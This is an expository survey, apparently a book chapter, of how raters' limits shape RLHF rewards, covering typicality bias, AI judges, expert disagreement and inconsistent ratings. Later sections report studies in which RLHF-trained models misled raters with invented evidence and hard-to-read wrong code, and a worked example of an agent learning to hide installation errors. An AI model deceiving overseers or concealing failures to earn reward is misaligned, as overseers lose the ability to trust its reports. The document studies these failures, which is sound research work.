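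The rater and a grandmaster have the same reward function because both want to win. If a year of study raised the rater's chance of winning from 30 to 70 per cent, the sacrifice would be worth 0.4 and the preference would reverse. The comparison is therefore as policy-derived, by the fixed-values test, as a move the rater might have played. Collecting more comparisons or adding raters of the same strength would not help.

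Developers could ask raters to assume that a much stronger player will take over, but people who cannot see how the attack works may not be able to imagine its success. It is usually more effective to show them more of the game. A player who would never have found the winning continuation can recognise checkmate when it appears on the board. The rater then has to judge a result, which takes much less skill than forecasting one. (A rater can still be wrong about the quality of finished work, which is the subject of a later section.)

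### Prejudgement and results

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a general argument from cases like this. They use the term "human prejudgement" for ratings that people give before an action has had its effects. They argue that training on such ratings limits how good a system can become, because it cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They want systems to learn from measured consequences, such as students' exam results for a teaching assistant. People can still supply the feedback if they report what happened, as when a patient says whether a headache went away. A doctor who grades the advice before the patient follows it is only predicting the result.

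The chess example supports them, since a program that follows the rater's preferences will avoid a winning move however strong the program becomes. But the ceiling depends on how well people judge, which can be far better than how well they perform. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which programs trained on people's ratings played an Atari bowling game better than their trainers did. Zhang and colleagues add that a trainer's skill at giving feedback could still limit the result. In bowling, the effect of an action is visible within seconds, so raters have little to forecast. Prejudgement is a more serious limit where a good action looks bad for a long time.

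Results also depend on the policy of whoever acts afterwards. If the beginner program tries the sacrifice and plays on, it will lose nine games in ten. Learning only from those results, it would value the move at −0.8, lower than the rater's estimate of −0.4. Results have the advantage of changing as the program improves, whereas the rater's estimate stays the same. But the program has to keep trying a losing move until it learns to follow it up. AlphaGo Zero reduced this problem by searching ahead before every move, which it could do because it had the exact rules of the game.

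There is no such simulator for patients, and their results arrive slowly and depend heavily on chance. Suppose one reply about a swollen ankle leads to serious harm in 1 per cent of cases and a better reply in 0.5 per cent. A trial would need about 4,700 patients for each reply to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. A doctor who knows why the question about breathlessness matters can identify the better reply in a minute. A trial with fewer patients might lead a learner to reward a careless reply that happened to do no harm. A good forecast avoids this mistake because it depends on the quality of the decision rather than on luck.

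Measured results can also leave out part of what people want. Rewarding a chatbot when patients report feeling better the next week encourages it to reassure them, but gives it little incentive to mention a risk that may take years to appear. A system that learns from consequences also has to let some harm happen before it learns that an action is dangerous. That may be acceptable in chess, but in medicine, a doctor who gives a reckless dose a low rating before anyone takes it can prevent the harm. This is one reason some safety proposals deliberately rely on overseers' foresight.

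## Raters who favour familiar answers

A rater who judges a finished answer doesn't have to predict anything, but her own habits can still affect her rating. If she is a doctor who ends most of her own replies with "take care", a reply that ends the same way may look slightly better to her than one that ends with "best wishes", although she has no reason to prefer either phrase. A reward model fitted to many such ratings would score answers partly by how familiar they are to her.

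### The distribution behind a set of comparisons

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, proved a theorem that can look like proof that this always happens. They start from the Luce choice rule, a standard model in mathematical psychology. It assumes that a rater has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$, which gives every possible answer a share of a fixed total, and that she chooses between two answers in proportion to their shares:

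$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_1) + p^*(y_2)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log p^*$ in place of the reward. The theorem is that if a rater follows this rule, the reward function that best fits her comparisons is

$$r(y) = \log p^*(y) + \text{constant}$$

The proof is short. Apart from a term that training cannot change, the loss used to fit a reward model is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the rater's choice probabilities and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. The loss therefore reaches its minimum when the model matches the rater on every pair, which means that it also matches her odds:

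$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\log p^*(y_1) - r(y_1) = \log p^*(y_2) - r(y_2)$. This has to hold for every pair, so $\log p^*(y) - r(y)$ must be the same for all answers. The result holds only with unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit that data, and some chance that the rater sees each possible pair.

In the swollen ankle example, the doctor's comparisons give rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for answers A, B and C. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so her implicit preference distribution gives A 70.5 per cent, B 26 per cent and C 3.5 per cent.

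### Preferring an answer and writing it

The reward model's distribution over answers does not describe how the doctor would reply, although it has the same form as a policy. She writes B 88 times in 100, C 12 times and A never. The theorem is compatible with this because it concerns only her comparisons. Anyone who follows the Bradley–Terry model on a finite set of answers has an implicit preference distribution, since we can always exponentiate the rewards and rescale them to add up to 1.

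The doctor's two distributions agree on the ratio between B and C, since 26 to 3.5 is about the same as 88 to 12, but they disagree completely on A. Reading $p^*$ as her policy assumes that she writes each answer as often as her preferences suggest, and only a sample of her writing could test that.

Dumoulin and colleagues themselves doubt that raters follow the Luce rule exactly, or that the recovered distribution would make a good policy for a language model. One reason is that replies differ in length. Suppose someone writes long replies 99 per cent of the time, spread evenly over a million wordings, and short replies 1 per cent of the time, spread evenly over ten. Each long reply then has a probability of about one in a million, and each short one has a probability of one in a thousand. If this person chose between replies according to those probabilities, they would pick a short reply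 over a long one 999 times in 1,000, even though they rarely write short replies.

Dumoulin and colleagues produced the same effect with a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. A simulated rater that applied the Luce rule to this model's probabilities preferred short sentences to long ones about 97 per cent of the time. With a rule that adjusts for length, the figure fell to 5 per cent. They proved that a learner can also recover $p^*$ under the adjusted rule, and under a family of others, provided it assumes the rule the rater uses. The same comparisons therefore fit different distributions under different rules, and the comparisons alone do not show which rule is right.

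When several raters contribute, the recovered distribution may not describe any of them. In one simulation, one rater liked iced coffee and another liked hot, but each preferred lukewarm coffee to the other's favourite. A model trained on their pooled comparisons, which did not record who made each one, learned to serve lukewarm coffee to both. In a similar test with language, one simulated rater liked short sentences and the other long ones, and the trained model wrote many more medium-length sentences than either rater would have.

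### Typicality bias in human ratings

A weaker claim is that people's judgements favour familiar text without simply reproducing what they would write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this tendency typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They base the idea on psychological findings that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

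They model the reward that a rater's choices express as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\alpha$ is the weight of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a base model, meaning one that has learned only to predict text. It gives high probability to typical wording, so its log-likelihood serves as a measure of how typical an answer is. If this model is right, the rater's implicit preference distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}}$. At $\alpha = 0$ it depends only on quality, and if all answers are equally good and $\alpha = 1$, it is the base model's own distribution.

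To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the more predictable answer tended to be the one rated more helpful. They measured predictability as the average log-likelihood per token under two base models. They also ran the test on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as an additional variable. *Verbalized Sampling* gives these estimates of the weight:

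| Base model | Pairs with equal correctness | All pairs, adjusted for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. In the matched pairs, raters were 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when it was one standard deviation more predictable than the other answer than when it was one standard deviation less predictable.

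A bias of this size would rarely overturn a clear difference in quality. If answer A is unusual enough that its average log-likelihood per token is 0.5 below B's, a weight of 0.57 reduces A's lead of 1 by about 0.29, so the doctor prefers A 67 per cent of the time instead of 73. A would lose its whole lead only if its average were about 1.75 below B's, which is nearly three standard deviations of the differences in the matched pairs. When two answers are about equally good, however, the bias can determine which one the rater prefers.

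Zhang and colleagues also used five base models to check four other sets of comparisons. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52 to 62 per cent of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because they did not match these pairs for quality, and a base model may give better answers a higher probability. In addition, GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the sets.

### How the bias narrows a model's answers

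Reinforcement learning can amplify even a small lean. We can rewrite the RLHF objective for a language model $\pi$, its average reward minus $\lambda$ times the penalty for drift, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}} \right]$$

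Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is $-\lambda$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\lambda}$. It is largest when the two are the same, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Substituting the biased reward turns the term $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ into an extra power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the noise $\epsilon(x)$ cancels because it is the same for every answer:

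$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\lambda}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}$$

Without the bias, $\gamma$ is 1, and equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Any positive $\alpha$ raises $\gamma$ above 1, which shifts probability towards the answers that were already more common.

Suppose a patient's question has two equally good answers, and the reference model gives one 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the exponent is 3. The cubes of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.216 and 0.064, so after training the model gives the first answer 77 per cent of the time. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third. If developers halve the penalty, the exponent rises to 5 and the first answer's share to 88 per cent. More comparisons from the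 same raters would not help, because even a perfectly fitted reward model would contain the bias.

The measured weights don't fit directly into this formula because the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer estimate uses the average per token. If every answer has $n$ tokens, the exponent becomes $1 + \alpha/(n\lambda)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer and 1.03 for a 200-token answer. The HelpSteer result therefore supports the direction of the effect, but for long answers the exponent is far smaller than in the example.

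Models often lose variety in training, a problem known as mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The model had evidently kept much of its variety, but this does not show that raters' tastes had hidden it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite research in which some families of models lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, before anyone had compared answers. They also cite an experiment in which RLHF reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

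Skobelev and colleagues also showed that the loss is reversible. They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, which in the example above rises from 52 to 65 per cent. On questions from three large social surveys, answers from three of their four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from human respondents. After enough fine-tuning on people's responses, the ratio was close to 1 for all four models. In this case, training on many people's responses preserved differences between them that a reward with a typicality bias would tend to remove.

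### What else could explain the lean

An answer can be correct and still be rambling, incomplete or badly organised. Raters have good reason to mark such answers down, but if these faults also make text harder to predict, the lower ratings will show up in the regression as typicality bias, even after adjusting for correctness. A stricter test would also match the answers for clarity, completeness and length.

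Some evidence suggests that unpredictable text often deserves a lower rating. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made a model's stories much less predictable, but one of the four they read contradicted itself about whether a river existed. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They rated eight pairs across the two methods and judged the more predictable story better in six. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, as did one of the more predictable ones. The sample is tiny and the researchers were the only raters, but the results show how hard it is to vary familiarity while keeping quality fixed.

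Even if raters prefer typical text purely because it is typical, that preference need not come from their own policies. The base model's likelihood measures what is common across a large body of writing, so an answer gets the same score whoever the rater is. The fixed-values test would help here. Suppose a doctor read a few hundred replies in an unfamiliar style. If she then stopped marking that style down, her earlier marks reflected what she was used to. If she still preferred conventional wording because patients follow it more easily, a learner should keep that preference. The HelpSteer ratings are not enough to separate these two cases.

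A reward model can also overvalue common words without any influence from raters, because developers usually build it from a base model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to a question such as what the greatest thing ever is. The models overvalued frequent words, even after adjusting for how positive the words were. The researchers suggest that the base model's probabilities may carry over into the reward, and compare the result with people's liking for things they have often seen.

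A later experiment shows that base models do leave traces of this kind. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed during training, but the two became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built from a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. This does not affect the HelpSteer estimate, which comes directly from people's ratings. But raters are only one possible source of a finished chatbot's preference for conventional answers.

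### AI judges and their own probabilities

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers. They can calculate how likely a model judge would have been to write each answer, which they can't do for a person, and so test directly whether the judge favours answers it was more likely to write.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight models' verdicts with people's votes on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5 per cent of the time. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5 per cent of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models. Some of it could arise without self-preference. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88 per cent of these pairs, and if some of the remaining votes were careless, even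 an unbiased judge would often have disagreed with those votes.

Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. Four of the six models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers clearly more than people did, as did several Llama models in a further test. For most of the judges, having written one of the answers made little difference. A judge's apparent preference for its own work may therefore be a preference for predictable text, which includes most of what it writes.

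Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference, so this explanation remains untested for it. They also suggest that a judge may give low marks to surprising text because it comes from a field the judge does not understand well. The bias would then come from missing knowledge, as did the doctor's high mark for the water tablet.

If a model's preferences as a judge followed from how it writes, training that changed its writing should also change its preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The copies wrote 1,389 usable stories on ten prompts, and each copy judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They measured a story's surprise as its average negative log-probability per token under a base model, and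 adjusted for differences in length. The table compares the first and last copies. The lean is how many percentage points more likely the judge is to choose a story when it is less surprising than the other by 1 per token. A negative lean means that the judge favours the more surprising story.

| Family | Change in the surprise of its own stories | Judge's lean towards predictable stories, before training | Judge's lean after training |
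|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −7.7% | +5.7 | +6.9 |
| Zephyr | −24.0% | −2.4 | −7.6 |

Both model families came to write more predictably, but neither clearly developed a stronger preference for predictable writing. The stories in an average pair differed in predictability by only 0.3 to 0.45 per token, so the increase in OLMo-2's preference amounts to about half a percentage point. With only ten prompts, the data cannot rule out an increase of about 5 percentage points for the pairs that differed most. The stories in each pair also came from two different stages of training, so a preference for later-stage writing could have hidden a preference for predictability or been mistaken for one.

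These results don't contradict those of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared fully trained LLM judges with people. A model could acquire a preference for predictable text from its pretraining data and keep it unchanged through later stages. OLMo-2 had such a preference before those later stages began.

The untrained judges also provide a direct test of whether a preference distribution is a policy, because the researchers repeated their analysis with surprise measured by each judge's own base model, which for these two is the judge itself. If a judge followed the length-adjusted Luce rule with its own writing probabilities, a difference in surprise of 1 per token would shift a nearly even choice at a rate of 25 percentage points. The measured rates were about 6 for OLMo-2 and zero for Zephyr's base model, so their verdicts had little to do with how likely they were to write each story. The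 judges were not choosing blindly, since both could tell a story from a scrambled copy of itself at least 97 per cent of the time.

The wording of the question affected the trained judges much more. Every judge reliably chose an intact story over the same words in random order when asked which text was better. None of the trained judges did so reliably when asked which was more creative, and Zephyr's supervised fine-tuned model chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time.

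## Raters who cannot do or check the task

A rater can still give the wrong mark when she has the finished answer in front of her and no preference for familiar text. Suppose the doctor gives a high mark to a poor reply about the swollen ankle. She may have wanted the right thing but failed to notice that the reply lacked it, as with the water tablet that would not have helped. She may have marked the reply by how closely it followed how she runs a consultation. Or she may have had no opinion and picked a number because the form required one. The training data contain the same high mark in all three cases.

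### What each cause does to the reward

When the doctor cannot tell whether an answer has the quality she wants, the reward model learns to reward whatever features convince her that it does. Training then produces answers with more of those features, whether or not the answers have the quality.

A rater who marks by her own method gives higher scores to answers that work the way she does. If she always gives advice before asking questions, and takes a point off any reply that asks questions first, a reward model trained on her scores learns to penalize those replies too.

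When a rater has no opinion and answers at random, the main effect is to shrink the learned differences in reward. For example, a rater might normally prefer answer B to answer C in 88 of 100 comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. If she answers 40 per cent of comparisons at random, she prefers B in only 73 of 100 and the learned difference falls to about 1, but B still has the higher reward. The ranking is less reliable if her answers depend on an irrelevant cue, such as the wording of a question, because the reward model can learn to value the cue.

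Three tests would help to tell these causes apart. The last row of the table shows a settled value for comparison.

| Why she gave the mark | She rates the same reply again weeks later | Somebody tells her the fact she missed | She spends some months working another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| She could not see the fault | Same mark | Mark changes | Same mark |
| The reply resembled her own practice | Same mark | Same mark | Mark changes |
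| She had no settled preference | Mark varies | Mark varies | Mark varies |
| She holds a settled value | Same mark | Same mark | Same mark |

These patterns are only tendencies, because a fault that the annotator half notices can also produce marks that vary from day to day. Under the fixed-values test, the marks in the first two rows are policy-derived. The test doesn't apply to the third row, because the annotator has no settled value to hold fixed.

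### Wrong answers that raters approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied raters who wanted correct answers but had little time to check them. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

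The table gives approval as a change in percentage points and the other results as percentages before and after RLHF. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
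| Questions; votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Programs; passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Carelessness does not explain the result, because readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests a student wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often.

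In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code for the first task had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The model in training could therefore rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so persuasive argument was the main way to earn reward.

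Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena rewards, a newer model, full passages and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore also depended on the older model or on other details of the set-up. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters often cannot check everything.

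Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. The measurements of human raters therefore still show that people can approve more wrong answers without putting in less effort. These measurements are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers, because a model that can earn approval with correct answers has less to gain from making wrong ones look right.

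### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of a system's behaviour. A person who asks an AI agent to install software, for example, may see only a log of its work. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened, $G(\tau)$ its true return and $o$ what the rater saw. The rater forms a belief $B(\tau' \mid o)$ about what might have happened and judges by the average return under that belief:

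$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}\left[G(\tau')\right]$$

An ordinary reward learner assumes that the rater saw everything, so it takes $G_{\text{obs}}$ for $G$.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error message −4, and a failure whose message the agent hid −5, because the user lacks the information needed to fix the problem. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it hid a failure. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20 per cent values the empty log at −1.

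If installations succeed 60 per cent of the time, an agent that shows its errors has an average return of 0.8 and one that hides them has 0.4, but the rater estimates these returns at 0.8 and 2.0. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors. The same would happen with any rater who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 80 per cent, even though such a rater wants the right outcome.

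Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. Some installers print nothing when they succeed. If the rater suspects that the lack of output means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues proved that these are the only two ways for the training to go wrong in this setting. Let $\bar E^{+}$ be how much the rater overestimates a policy's results on average, counting underestimates as zero, and let $\bar E^{-}$ be the corresponding average for underestimates. Then

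$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi)$$

where $J$ is a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the return it appears to have. Suppose RLHF finds a policy that appears better than the truly best one but is worse. The difference $\bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}$ must then be larger for the RLHF policy, so the rater either overestimates it more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the rater.

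A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can correct for some of this, but not always all of it. A log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had been ready to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of their values from the feedback. If that average is 4, both values could be 4, or the open method could be worth 0 and the secretive one 8. A learner that settled on the second pair would still teach the agent to hide errors. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the simulated rater's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck.

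The belief model doesn't have to be perfect. Lang and colleagues also proved that if the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But real people do not hold beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs about features instead:

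$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_{\omega}(o)\, R(\omega)$$

Here $R(\omega)$ is how much the rater values feature $\omega$, and $\epsilon_{\omega}(o)$ is how strongly they believe it is present. This also covers a rater who sees the whole output but cannot assess it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof too advanced for them.

In the water tablet case, the doctor sees every word of the reply but wrongly believes that the tablet will reduce the swelling. A learner that assumes she knows it won't may conclude that she likes prescriptions. A learner that knows what she believes can attribute her high mark to the expected relief from swelling, then look for replies that provide it. This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she thinks every effective treatment is safe and every ineffective one is unsafe, the learner cannot tell from her marks how much she values each quality.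 Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent what raters believe, but had not tested the idea.

### Whether AI assistance restores accuracy

Developers can also help raters see what they would otherwise miss. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time, the majority verdict of several raters 80.6 per cent, and an AI checker with a search engine 87.7 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

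The researchers then gave the human raters ten forms of help. Search results and quoted evidence worked best on the 280 difficult sentences and brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, which implies that people judged about 85 per cent of those sentences correctly. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led people to rely too much on the AI. As raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

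Evidence on debate, in which AI models argue for different answers in front of a judge, is also encouraging, with limits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that judges who start out less confident gain more from debate. The doctor is confident about water tablets, so she might gain less than a colleague who had doubts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to label answers for training. It notes that AI critics have helped people find faults in summaries and code but can also invent faults. A rater who cannot check an answer may be unable to tell which faults are real.

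### Reliability that varies by subject

Raters do not all miss the same things. A heart specialist may judge replies about swollen ankles well and replies about rashes badly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, represent this by letting the rationality parameter depend on the comparison:

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta_i(y_1, y_2)\,[\,r(y_1) - r(y_2)\,]\big)$$

The function $\beta_i$ describes where rater $i$ is reliable. Suppose the heart specialist has a $\beta$ of 3 on ankles and 0.3 on rashes. When one reply is better than another by 1, she chooses it 95 per cent of the time on ankles and 57 per cent on rashes. A learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 for everything will infer a gap of 3 on ankles and 0.3 on rashes. It will rank the replies correctly but treat a mistake about a rash as a tenth as important as an equally serious mistake about an ankle.

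Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the model with four simulated raters, each an expert on a different part of a task. Always asking the most expert rater, rather than choosing one at random, raised the average score from 396 to 756 on a simulated pole-balancing task and from 259 to 890 on a simulated walking task. The pole-balancing scores varied widely over only five runs, so the improvement in walking is more convincing. They also found that some comparisons fall outside every rater's expertise, as might happen if a heart specialist and a skin specialist had to compare a reply about an ankle with one about a rash. Choosing more similar pairs reduced this problem, although in pole balancing it helped only when combined with a preference for informative pairs.

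The learner in these tests could look up who was most expert, which no developer can do with real people. The model also treats ignorance as noise, so it does not fit a doctor who wrongly believes that water tablets help this kind of swelling and prefers the worse answer nine times in ten. To account for those choices, the model would have to rank the answers in the wrong order or give the doctor a negative $\beta$.

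### Experts who apply different standards

Fully qualified raters can still disagree almost completely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each scored 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, they rated every response on eight factors, using five-point scales.

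The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 count as poor, and the factors ranged from 0.087, for whether the response was clear about the limits of an AI system, to 0.295, for active listening. Raters disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

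Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to professional frameworks, the mental models and methods that psychiatrists use in practice. In interviews, one psychiatrist said they first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Another gave most weight to whether it would encourage a person to seek help, and the third to whether it suited the person's culture. If these priorities come from how each psychiatrist treats patients, each one's scores partly measure how closely a response resembles their own practice, and averaging the scores gives a standard that none of the three holds.

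The factor with the lowest agreement is not a good example of this, however. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI. These included 163 of the 170 responses that the first psychiatrist gave a 4. No psychiatrist gives patients such a reminder, so the third psychiatrist cannot have copied this rule from clinical practice. It is either a view about how chatbots should behave or a stricter reading of the scale. Because the third psychiatrist gave nearly every response the same score, the scores also show little about which responses handled the matter better.

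Two psychiatrists could also differ because one knows more about what happens to patients afterwards. The researchers collected neither replies written by the psychiatrists themselves nor new scores after the psychiatrists had seen evidence about outcomes, so they could not separate the effects of practice from those of knowledge and values.

Interviews are also an uncertain guide to how people score. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to imitate nine experts who rated business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about their background made the model's predictions less accurate for seven of the experts and more accurate for one. The experts may have relied on knowledge they could not put into words, or their later explanations may not have matched how they reached their scores. The adaptation method may also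 have made poor use of the criteria.

### Ratings without a settled preference

Some ratings reflect no stable standard. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and give a different answer when asked again. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in two collections of ratings of AI prompts and responses. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to much the same request in different words.

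In the first collection, the same person had rated both exchanges in 683 very similar pairs, and in 136 of those pairs the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the text was identical. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, 14 showed a preference made up on the spot, four came from confusion about the task and one reflected a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only ratings already known to be inconsistent, and the researchers sorted the cases partly by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference.

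In the second collection, people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The inconsistency therefore biased the ratings in a way that adding more raters would not average out.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. The scale stops at 100, so someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can't be very inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore favour strict raters as well as people with settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this filtering improves a trained reward model.

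Consistency checks would also miss the other two causes. The doctor may approve water tablets every time, and the third psychiatrist was extremely consistent about reminders. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions cannot detect people who consistently apply their own interpretation of a criterion. Developers have to ask raters what they take the criterion to mean, or compare how different groups use it, to find these people.

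### When an expert's skill should count

Whether developers should correct for differences in skill depends on what they want raters to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment by applying the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative group, they can have the authority to decide because of whom they represent. As an example of the first role, Ouyang and colleagues said that their contractors extended the researchers' own preferences, and selected contractors partly for agreement with the researchers.

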